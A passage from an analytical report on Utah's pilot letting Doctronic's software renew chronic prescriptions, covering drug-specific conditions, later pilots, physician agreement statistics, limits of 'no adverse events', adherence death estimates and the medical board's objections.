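| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding and other warning signs before each renewal; limit the first supply to 30 days; require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that | No |
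| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew short courses automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that | No |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 | No |

These conditions address weaknesses in the general workflow. For the three clot-preventing drugs, patients would answer questions about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any yes would send the case to a physician. For steroids, the rule would stop the software from treating a short course for a flare-up as a continuing prescription. Physicians would also check long-term prednisone users for high blood sugar, bone loss and suppression of the adrenal glands, which produce the body's own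 steroids.

The requirement for laboratory results also goes beyond Option B. A patient who declines to share a record could still renew atorvastatin, but would have to provide laboratory results from another source before renewing apixaban. This further weakens the claim that the list excludes drugs that need laboratory monitoring.

Four drugs on the list have no condition of their own: ticagrelor, hydrochlorothiazide, levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan. The first two are similar to drugs that do have one. Ticagrelor prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel, and hydrochlorothiazide is closely related to chlorthalidone.

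Only the removal of flecainide has been clearly confirmed publicly. The office's FAQ lists it as removed, along with butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache medicines. If the state has removed nothing else, 190 of the original 192 entries remain.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, mentions one drug removed, better requirements for health records and "clarification of process on certain drugs". This suggests the state adopted some version of Option B and of the other conditions, but the slides give no details. The memorandum called for the conditions to be added to the agreement, but the only one the FAQ lists among the agreement's changes is the one on flecainide. Until the state publishes more, nobody outside the programme can be sure that a patient on apixaban needs recent laboratory results for a renewal.

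### The later agreements

Utah has since approved pilots from other companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported the agreement with Legion Health in April. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state added three more pilots in October, for first acne prescriptions, prescription renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

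| Company | What its AI may handle | First prescriptions? | What it must achieve before prescribing without prior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | No | More than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests |
| August AI | Renewals of existing prescriptions | No | The benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosis of milder acne and prescription of creams and gels | Yes | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases |

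At first, none of the three companies may let its AI prescribe without human review. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the October pilots could eventually run without that review. The fourth company, Expect Fitness, does not prescribe, but its software may assess symptoms and provide physical therapy exercises.

Legion's agreement is narrower than Doctronic's and has clearer standards. It excludes controlled substances, antipsychotics, new prescriptions and dose changes, according to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The software must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. It passes the first phase if physicians disagree with it on at most 4 of 250 requests. In the second phase, physicians review 1,000 more requests after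 the renewals are issued, and the limit is 9 disagreements.

Doctronic's software might not have met that standard. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians initially agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. Agreement rates are a weak test of safety, but Legion's pass marks would at least stop a system from advancing when physicians often disagree with it.

Unlike the renewal services, Nolla uses software to make the diagnosis and choose the treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month. The office limits it to low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. The software may not prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also block or escalate cases involving patients who are under 18,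 pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

In Nolla's first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and in the third they audit at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event at any stage would return the service to full physician review. These rules are stricter than Doctronic's, even though a skin cream is usually less dangerous than a heart drug. The state may have learned from the earlier pilot, but first prescriptions also warrant more care because the patient may never have taken the drug before.

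*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme. The office's FAQ lists neither among the organisations whose AI may prescribe. They may have joined to evaluate the pilots, since the FAQ gives academic health organisations the job of reviewing decision records and testing the companies' safeguards.

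## What do the results from Utah show?

The public results from Utah mostly measure how often physicians agreed with Doctronic's software. Physicians accepted most of its recommendations, and neither the company nor the state has reported serious harm. But as far as public accounts show, a physician has checked every renewal before it went out, so these results can't establish how safe the software would be without that check.

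### The evidence before launch

When Utah announced the programme in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which compared the system with physicians on 500 urgent-care cases. All the researchers belonged to Doctronic's research group, and they included both of the company's founders. In July 2026, the paper was still the only publication about the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

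Each patient first chatted with the software, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, compared the two notes. The software's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 cases (81%), and the plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%).

The main weakness is that the clinicians received the software's note before they saw the patient. Some of the agreement may therefore come from clinicians following the software rather than reaching the same answer independently, and the study can't separate the two.

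The 99.2% also reflects a lenient test, in which GPT-4 judged whether the two plans were consistent and safe, allowing for minor differences. The diagnoses differed in 95 cases but the plans differed in only four, probably because many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis. For example, a "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis" are both treated with rest and fluids.

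The test of diagnostic agreement may have been too strict. A physician reviewed 97 cases that GPT-4 had classed as mismatches and found that the diagnoses were the same in 36, which would raise the match rate to about 88%. In the other 61, the physician preferred the software's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, and could not decide in 17. However, the physician could easily tell which notes came from the software.

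Even without its flaws, this study would provide little evidence about renewals. Its patients had new symptoms they could describe, and the most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Patients who want more lisinopril often feel well, and the reason to delay their renewal may be a blood test they have forgotten. The study did not assess whether the software detects a missing blood test, reads a pill bottle correctly or identifies that another physician has stopped the drug.

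### The first five months

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a short account of it in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its software and physicians above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

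In May, the state published percentages for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare describe. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory work. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | What the physicians decided | Requests per 1,000 |
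|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Escalated | Physician found the escalation overcautious | 87 |

Neither article gives the number of requests behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state should have it, because Doctronic's monthly reports must include counts of requests, approvals, denials and physicians' decisions, according to Healthesystems. The precision of the percentages depends on that number. If physicians reviewed 100 recommendations and agreed with 91% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, it would run from 89% to 93%.

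Most renewal requests are probably sound, so software could reach a high agreement rate by approving nearly all of them. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that Doctronic's software escalated more than a quarter of requests, and that physicians thought it was right to do so in 69% of those cases.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. That would spare some patients a delay, but it could also let through requests that the software is right to escalate. If a looser setting released all 87 overcautious escalations and one in ten of the 193 justified ones, doubtful renewals per 1,000 requests would rise from 22 to about 41. After any such change, the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer describe the software in use. The state said in its data sheet that it welcomed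 overcaution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it.

### How 91% became 97%

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was safe, and a second physician reviewed these cases. The second physician approved renewal in about two thirds of them. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

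This method can only raise the figure, because second physicians saw the renewals that the first had questioned but not the ones the first had approved. If second physicians were just as strict overall, then out of every 100 recommendations they would also have questioned about six that the first had accepted, leaving only 85% approved by both. The same software could therefore score 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from both physicians, the first or either one.

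A second opinion is still useful, since some requests for more information are unnecessary. But the either-physician rule counts a renewal as appropriate whenever physicians disagree about it, which is a strange choice for a safety measure. If one physician wants a kidney test and another doesn't, counting the renewal as appropriate doesn't show what the test would have found.

The reviewers were physicians employed by Doctronic, which benefits from a high agreement rate. They also judged each renewal after the software had made its recommendation, using information the software had gathered. Both conditions make disagreement less likely than it would be with an outside physician who read the patient's full record first, though they don't show that the reviewers were careless or biased.

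### The October figures

On October 22, the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from Doctronic's reports to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises them. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in those cases both physicians disagreed with the AI.

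Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests were completed, which is at most 26% and far below the 72% that the state reported for the first five months. The two percentages probably have different denominators. The 72% seems to cover requests that reached a clinical decision, whereas the 2,317 may also include patients who gave up, failed the identity check, had an unreadable label or wanted a drug that was not on the list. If the software still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, it would have decided at most about 830, and roughly 1,500 requests would have ended earlier.

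That is only an estimate, and "completed by the AI" is ambiguous for a pilot in which physicians approved each renewal. Nonalgorithmic also does not explain what happened to the other requests. This matters for judging the service's benefits, because a patient who gave up and stopped taking the drug may have been much worse off than one who went back to their own clinic the next day.

Nonalgorithmic does not give the number of reviewed renewals either, so the exact rate of flagged cases is unknown. If physicians reviewed 600 renewals, the 13 flagged cases would be 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.7%. If they reviewed fewer, the rate would be higher. It would be 3%, matching the share that neither physician approved in the first five months, if they reviewed about 430.

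These 13 cases are probably the most informative result in the Utah data. The physicians thought these renewals were unsafe even though they saw the software's reasoning, had limited records and worked for the company. A rate of 2.2% would mean 2,200 such recommendations in every 100,000. Not all would harm a patient, but an end-to-end system would send them to the pharmacy unless another safeguard stopped them.

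Outside scrutiny of these numbers has only begun. Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the state was reviewing them with 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators in October, along with its new pilots. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic planned to publish its own studies before the end of 2026.

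### What "no adverse events" can rule out

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but the number of renewals is small, so the rate of harm could still be high enough to matter at a larger scale.

Suppose each renewal has the same chance *p* of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

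(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the true rate may be much lower or zero. Hayat and colleagues applied the same logic when they found no invented diagnoses or treatments in 500 notes. Their upper limit was 0.7%, slightly higher than the 0.6% the rule gives.

The rule assumes that someone would notice every case of harm. If only half of them come to light, the limit doubles.

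| Renewals without reported harm | Where the number comes from | Upper limit if all harm comes to light | Upper limit if half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Threshold for one medication group | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 600 | Slightly more than the AI completed by September | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,250 | First two phases of the signed agreement | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 30,000 | Number needed to rule out one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

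An upper limit of 0.24% still allows 240 seriously harmed patients in 100,000 renewals. The upper limit for a particular drug is much higher. If only 10 of the first 250 cardiovascular renewals were for sacubitril-valsartan, a clean record would leave an upper limit of 26% for that drug (the exact formula is needed for so few renewals).

Doctronic and the state would also probably not learn of most harm. A patient with a dangerously high potassium level might go to an emergency department that has no reason to tell either of them. Kidney damage can develop for months without symptoms. A patient who received a 90-day supply in September would still have been taking those tablets when KUER published its report.

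Repeat customers also reduce the amount of evidence. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Six hundred renewals from 300 people provide less information than 600 from different people, because someone who is careful about blood tests for one drug is probably careful about them for the others.

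### Agreement and outcome

Physicians and software can agree on a renewal that harms the patient. If the lisinopril patient says their blood tests were fine and a physician approves the renewal without seeing the results, the case counts as agreement, even if the last kidney test is out of date and the patient's potassium is now too high. If a more careful physician asks for the test and it comes back normal, the case counts against the software even though the patient was not harmed.

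The state's procedure is better at examining disagreements than shared mistakes. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that every disagreement between the software and a physician gets a further review and a risk score. It did not describe a similar check for the large majority of cases, in which the two agree. These cases include any errors that arose because both lacked the same information. The department also invited the board to judge performance by agreement and escalation rates, which can be calculated without checking on patients' health.

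In the Kenyan trial, better treatment plans did not clearly reduce treatment failures. By contrast, physicians might find renewal software's decisions slightly worse than their own, yet patients could do better because fewer of them would run out of medicine.

Pre-issue review also changes the outcome that researchers want to measure. When a physician stops a bad renewal, nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient. In one of the earlier examples, reviewers caught 60% of the errors, so without them two and a half times as many wrong renewals would have reached patients. A clean safety record in phase one is therefore evidence about the software and the physicians together.

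Phase two would provide more direct evidence, because renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. But under the signed agreement, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before issue, so only the next 1,000 would count towards this evidence. If none of those 1,000 renewals caused harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be 0.3%. Even that result would not quite measure the software acting alone, since a prompt reviewer could still reach some patients before they took the tablets.

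### What a controlled comparison would measure

The state plans to track safety, efficiency, cost, how quickly patients get their medicine and whether they keep taking it. These are sensible measures, but they need a comparison group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its May memorandum that nobody can yet confidently describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewal, partly because the people who choose the service may differ from other patients. They may be younger and healthier, which would make the service look safe. They may also be people without a regular clinician, who are more likely to have missed their blood tests.

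Random assignment would solve this problem. Researchers could test whether the service is better than ordinary care by taking a group of patients whose prescriptions are running out, offering the service to a random half, and leaving the other half with their usual clinic. They could test whether physicians' checks make a difference by randomising Doctronic's users to review before or after the prescription is issued. Both trials should include everyone assigned to a group in their results, even patients whose requests failed. Otherwise, a service could improve its results by turning away difficult cases.

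Researchers would then need to measure:

- the number of days each patient went without medicine
- whether patients had the blood tests and appointments that were due
- blood pressure, potassium and similar results at the end of the supply
- emergency visits and hospital admissions, from hospital records rather than from patients' reports
- the share of renewals that were wrong, according to independent physicians who have the full record and don't know who made the decision

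Serious harm is the hardest of these to study because it is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in hospital admissions from 0.5% to 1%, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in nine months. At that pace, recruiting both groups would take about three years, even if every request came from a different person.

Overdue tests are much easier to study. If 60% of patients in one group and 50% in the other got their overdue test within 90 days, a trial with about 390 patients per group could detect the difference. It could show whether patients who renew through software miss the monitoring that a clinic would have arranged, but it could not rule out rare harms.

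## What is gained and lost when a renewal no longer involves a clinician?

Utah has had to decide about automatic renewal without a controlled comparison, which would take years. The state's AI office expects automatic renewal to help people who would otherwise run out of medicine, while its medical licensing board fears it will keep people on drugs that nobody has reassessed. Both effects are likely, and which is larger depends on what would have happened to the same patients without automatic renewal.

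### The case for removing the obstacle

People with high blood pressure often feel equally well with or without their tablets, so they may stop treatment over even a small obstacle. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its memorandum that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software could renew an eligible drug in minutes. It expects the largest benefits for people who live in rural areas, lack a regular clinician or are changing doctors. Comparing software with the wait for an appointment is fair for these groups, but a patient with a regular clinic usually waits only for a reply to a message, which takes days at most if the clinic is well organised.

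Perrone reports that Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes software will also help physicians by taking over so many routine tasks that each could look after thousands more patients.

Some renewals also seem to serve no medical purpose. In the Hawaii study, the pharmacy students most often recommended changing the quantity supplied or the number of refills, and clinicians accepted 59 of 75 such recommendations. Prudencio and Kim give the example of a 30-day prescription without refills, which the clinic has to renew every month. A 90-day supply with three refills would need one renewal a year. If a clinician readily agrees to that change, the old end date was probably never meant to prompt a reassessment. This supports the complaint about needless obstacles, but it also shows that prescribers can remove many of them without AI.

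### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

To show how much is at stake, the Utah office cites an estimate that missed medicines are associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable costs. It attributes both figures to *Adherence and health care costs* (Iuga and McGuire, 2014), which contains the cost range but no count of deaths.

*Interventions to Improve Adherence to Self-administered Medications for Chronic Diseases*, a well-known 2012 review by Viswanathan, Golin and colleagues, mentions the number once, in its introduction. It cites a 2003 meta-analysis of trials that tried to improve adherence, meaning how closely patients follow their prescriptions, which is an odd source for a national death count.

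Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that sells adherence programmes, tried to find the figure's origin in 2009. She describes the search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). She followed citations from paper to paper until she reached a report on death statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The report did not mention missed medicines, and was unlikely to, because it drew on death certificates, which do not allow a physician to enter non-adherence as a cause. Firlik put the figure in her pitch to investors anyway, partly because competitors and respected journals used it. She has since stopped using it, although she suspects the real number is higher.

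Merck Manuals' *Adherence to a Medication Regimen* applies the figure only to deaths from cardiovascular disease, while AJMC (2026), a trade publication, uses it for "preventable deaths" without that restriction.

The conference abstract *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* at least states its assumptions. It estimates that poor adherence causes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease, about 8% of all deaths from that disease. Its model assumes that half of patients take their medicines poorly and includes only drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. Because its scope is narrower, the estimate doesn't contradict the larger figure of 125,000, but that figure should not be treated as a measurement.

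### Why people who take their tablets live longer

Estimates of this kind are hard to make because patients who take their medicines differ from those who don't. The classic example is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in heart attack survivors. After five years, 18.2% of patients assigned to the cholesterol drug clofibrate had died, compared with 19.4% of those assigned to placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of patients who took most of their tablets had died, compared with 24.6% of the rest, according to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*.

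Good adherence is associated with lower mortality even when the tablets are placebos. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* cites an analysis of 21 studies in which good adherence to drug therapy was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.56. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, cites an analysis of eight trials in which good adherence to placebo was associated with 44% lower mortality, which is almost the same reduction. A placebo can't prevent heart attacks, so most of its apparent benefit must come from other things that careful patients do, such as exercising or not smoking, or from illness that makes other patients stop their tablets.

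The same difficulty affects comparisons between places. Gardezi, Aitken and Jilani (2023), in *The Impact of Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Drug Therapy*, found about seven more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 adults for each additional percentage point of non-adherence to blood pressure drugs. Their analysis included socio-economic variables, but areas where people miss more tablets may still differ in diet, smoking or access to hospitals.

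Randomised trials have shown that blood pressure drugs and statins prevent strokes and heart attacks, so some patients must die because of long gaps in treatment. But closing those gaps probably helps less than a comparison of careful and careless patients suggests.

Taking the wrong drug reliably can also kill. Scialli and colleagues describe trials of drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in which patients who took them reliably had almost three times the odds of dying (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 8.11). Flecainide, which the Utah office's memorandum proposed removing from Doctronic's list, is this type of drug. A service that helps people keep taking their tablets increases the effect of the original prescription, whether good or bad.

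### How many lapses could easier renewal prevent?

Even a reliable death count would not show what automatic renewal could achieve, since people miss medicines for many reasons. The relevant number is:

deaths prevented = deaths from missed medicines × share caused by renewal problems × share of those that the service prevents

Suppose renewal problems cause 5% of the deaths and automatic renewal prevents half of those. It would then save about 3,100 people a year nationally if the total is 125,000 deaths, or about 900 if it is 37,000. The 5% is only an illustration, and both estimates rise or fall in proportion to it.

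Surveys point to other reasons why patients go without their medicines. Iuga and McGuire cite a survey of 10,000 patients in which the most common were forgetting (24%), side effects (20%), cost (17%) and doubt that the drug would do much (14%). If each patient gave one reason, that leaves a quarter for everything else, including trouble with renewals. In a survey of Medicare beneficiaries, more than half of those who had left a prescription unfilled said they expected it to cost too much. These people already had a prescription, so getting one faster would not have helped.

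Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, report that Americans never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. Renewal software can't help patients who never fill their first prescription. It might help some who stop too early, but not those who take their medication at the wrong time or dose.

Some obstacles do affect whether patients get and take their drugs. Surescripts, which sells electronic prescribing services, analysed 40 million prescription records with pharmacies and benefit managers and found that patients collected 10% more of their new prescriptions when the prescriber sent them electronically instead of on paper. Iuga and McGuire report that giving heart attack survivors their drugs free of charge raised adherence by only 4 to 6 percentage points, although some vascular events became less common.

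Better adherence does not always lead to better health. Viswanathan and colleagues reviewed 62 US trials of reminders, education, case management and similar help. Adherence improved in 33 trials, 18 of which also reported improvement in at least one health outcome. The successful programmes often involved repeated contact with a nurse or pharmacist, and automatic renewal removes that contact.

Easier renewal would therefore probably change little for most patients and a great deal for a few. Someone who wants the drug, can afford it and has no one to renew it may go from no treatment to full treatment in one evening. Firlik's patients were different. When she asked families why someone with a brain haemorrhage had stopped taking their blood pressure drug, they often said the patient was "not a pill person".

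### The medical board's letter

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board sent the state a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill to check for side effects and new drug interactions, confirm that the medicine still works, and adjust the dose if needed. Without this, they warned, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the programme only after its launch, and asked the state to suspend it immediately pending further discussion.

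KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that several board members had already criticised Doctronic at a meeting in March for renewing drugs without seeing the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would change until patients had died. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told members that physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient. A physician who withholds further refills to get a patient to come in for a blood test therefore can't stop Doctronic from renewing the drug.

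The state refused the suspension a day later. In its letter, the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that a physician was still approving every renewal, which it said kept the pilot at the standard of care. It also cited the ban on changing treatment and the requirement that patients see a physician at regular intervals. The department wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. KUER noted that the letter does not include the reviewers' overall conclusions. In a separate statement to the station, the department said the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions".

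The board's claim is too strong if "refill" has its strict meaning. A prescriber who grants three refills has already decided that the patient can safely go without reassessment until the refills run out. For renewals, the claim reasonably describes what should happen, but practice often differs. At the Mayo Clinic practices described earlier, clinicians approved most requests even when monitoring was overdue.

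The state's reply has a larger gap. Physician approval of every renewal answers the board's concern about the pilot as it stood in April, but the later phases are meant to test whether the software can do without that approval. The ban on changing treatment also answers only part of the board's objection. It prevents the software from choosing a bad new dose, but a reassessment sometimes leads to a lower dose or a different drug, and the software can make that happen only by referring the case to a physician. Much therefore depends on how often patients must see a physician.

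Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the programme. He saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data and worried that patients could be harmed without anyone learning much from the pilot. The previous section's figures give some support to his concern about how much can be learned, since agreement rates are a poor measure of patients' health.

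### What careful reviewers find

If each renewal really is a reassessment, careful reviewers should find things to change. The Hawaii study partly tests this. In that study, a pharmacist had to approve each student recommendation before it went to the patient's clinician.

| Recommendation | Number made | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Change the quantity or number of refills | 75 | 59 |
| Order a laboratory test | 43 | 25 |
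| Schedule an appointment | 23 | 16 |
| Switch to a similar drug | 16 | 13 |
| Change the form, such as one large tablet for two small ones | 10 | 7 |
| Stop the drug | 8 | 4 |
| Change the dose | 7 | 3 |
| Add a missing drug | 2 | 1 |

Few of these recommendations resemble the decisions in the board's letter. In almost two years, clinicians accepted eight recommendations to stop a drug, change a dose or add a drug. They also accepted 13 switches, some only to save the patient money. Stopping one drug may still matter more than extending dozens of supplies. Prudencio and Kim suggest that clinicians may have postponed larger changes until they saw the patient.

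Prudencio and Kim do not report how many requests the students checked, so the share with a problem is unknown, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. Thirty-five students worked in groups of two or three for six weeks at a time and reviewed requests about three days a week, which adds up to at least 210 review days. They made fewer than one recommendation per review day. If ten faxed requests arrived each day, at most about 9% led to a recommendation, and about half of those concerned only the quantity or form of the drug.

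The study had no comparison group, so the clinicians might have noticed some of the same problems without the review. Prudencio and Kim cite an earlier study with a comparison group, in which a clinical pharmacist's review identified significantly more medication problems than the usual process. This suggests that careful review finds problems that ordinary renewal misses, so replacing ordinary renewal with software may lose less than the board fears.

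Tests and appointments made up 66 of the 184 recommendations. Software could have found most of these with simple rules about dates if it could read the chart. For this kind of problem, access to the record matters more than whether a person or a program reads it. Doctronic's software relies on the patient's answers, so it may do worse than a much simpler program inside a clinic's system.

Other findings depend on someone looking beyond the requested drug. One type of recommendation was to add a statin after a stroke. Another was to replace the heart drug carvedilol with metoprolol in a patient who used an asthma inhaler, because carvedilol can make breathing worse. A service that may only continue the requested drug or escalate the request has little reason to look for a missing drug.

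Finding a problem did not always lead to action. Clinicians did not accept 18 of the 43 recommendations for laboratory tests, and gave no response to 11 of them. Some had good reasons, but a patient whose clinician does not respond to a reminder is no better protected than one whose renewal is handled by software that never flags the problem.

### Supplies that already involve little reassessment

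Many patients already receive medicine for months without a new decision by a clinician. In England, electronic repeat dispensing lets a general practitioner authorise up to a year of supplies at once, and the pharmacist asks before each supply whether anything has changed. Portugal's 12-month prescriptions work similarly. Utah's memorandum concentrates on three other routes: emergency supplies from pharmacists, telehealth, and the renewal queues of ordinary clinics.

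| Arrangement | Who decides that treatment may continue | What that person or software can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long prescription or repeat dispensing | The prescriber, in advance | The patient's chart |
| Emergency supply in Utah | A pharmacist, after the refills run out | The pharmacy's record and often the patient |
| Telehealth renewal | A clinician who may never have met the patient | The patient's answers, often without earlier records |
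| Clinic renewal queue | The prescriber or a covering colleague | The chart, if they open it |
| Doctronic without prior review | Software | A dispensing record, a label and the patient's answers |

Most US states let pharmacists continue a long-term drug when they can't reach the prescriber. Only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict this to declared emergencies, according to the memorandum. A Utah pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed, so a patient who last collected 90 tablets could apparently receive as many as Doctronic would provide.

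Repeat dispensing and automatic renewal differ in when the decision is made. A physician who writes a year-long prescription has judged from the patient's condition that a year is safe. Someone with unstable kidney function might get only a month. Automatic renewal starts when that period ends, and the software cannot determine whether the physician chose the end date for a medical reason or out of habit. Good results from repeat dispensing would therefore be more direct evidence for longer prescriptions for stable patients than for renewal by software.

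The office uses its three comparisons to argue that requiring a full health record would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than other routes have to meet. This argument has some force on fairness but is weaker on safety, because the memorandum gives no figures on how patients fare under any of the three. It does describe hurried queues as a contributor to medication errors when patients move between providers, and it links emergency departments' reliance on dispensing records or patients' memories with discrepancies in prescriptions. Showing that Doctronic is no worse than these routes would not show that any of them is good enough.

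The memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. A dose may no longer be right if kidney function, blood pressure or mood has changed since the last visit, and neither a dispensing record nor one conversation with the software reliably captures those changes. The office concludes that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency departments is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic.

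Yet it also recommends letting patients decline to share their records, partly on the grounds that the information available to Doctronic is "comparable" to that of established routes. Its list of eligible drugs is meant to reconcile the two positions, but it still includes drugs that need regular blood tests.

### Automatic renewal compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the software with different alternatives. The board compares it with a clinician who reassesses the patient, while the office compares it with a clinician who barely reviews the renewal. The estimates of deaths are based on a comparison with no treatment at all.

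In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients request a renewal, and 30 of the requests are unsafe. A careful reviewer catches 24 of the 30, while a hurried reviewer and the software each catch 9. Because clinics take time to answer, 20 patients with safe requests run out of medicine under either reviewer, compared with 10 under the software.

| What happens to the 1,000 requests | Unsafe renewals issued | Patients with sound requests who run out |
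|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 6 | 20 |
| Hurried review | 21 | 20 |
| Automatic renewal | 21 | 10 |
| No renewal | 0 | 970 |

On these numbers, automatic renewal is better than hurried review, because it makes the same errors and leaves fewer people without medicine. It is also much better than no renewal for almost any drug worth taking. Compared with careful review, it prevents 10 more lapses but allows 15 more unsafe renewals, so it is better only if the average lapse does more than one and a half times as much harm as the average unsafe renewal.

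The length of a lapse affects that balance. Two days without lisinopril will rarely hurt anyone, but several months without it may. Patients of a slow but careful clinic mostly face short gaps, while people without a clinician face long ones and are also the most likely to have an overdue blood test. People without a clinician have the most to gain from an automatic renewal, but a 90-day supply could also remove their most pressing reason to find a doctor.

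Doctronic is open to both groups, so its average effect depends on who signs up. Even fairly unreliable software could do more good than harm if it mainly attracts people who would otherwise have stopped their treatment, but it could make care worse if most users already have an attentive clinic and just want a faster answer. The company could get some idea of which patients it attracts by asking each one when their tablets will run out and what they would do without the service.

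## What goes wrong when automated requests are accepted without review?

Some unsafe renewals come from poor judgement, but in many documented failures the request itself was wrong and nobody questioned it. For example, a clinician had already stopped the drug, or the patient's dose had changed. Without review, an earlier error can reach the patient again with every supply.

### Drugs that a clinician has stopped

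A pharmacy may receive no notice when a clinician stops a drug. Lourenco, Bursua and Groo (2016) explain that electronic prescribing software sent pharmacies new prescriptions and refills but not stop orders, which appeared only in the clinic's own record. They describe five patients whose pharmacies dispensed drugs that clinicians had discontinued electronically. According to Scientific American's *Pharmacies Dispense Meds Even after Docs Stop Prescription*, doctors might assume that the pharmacy learns of a stopped drug automatically, as it does of a new one.

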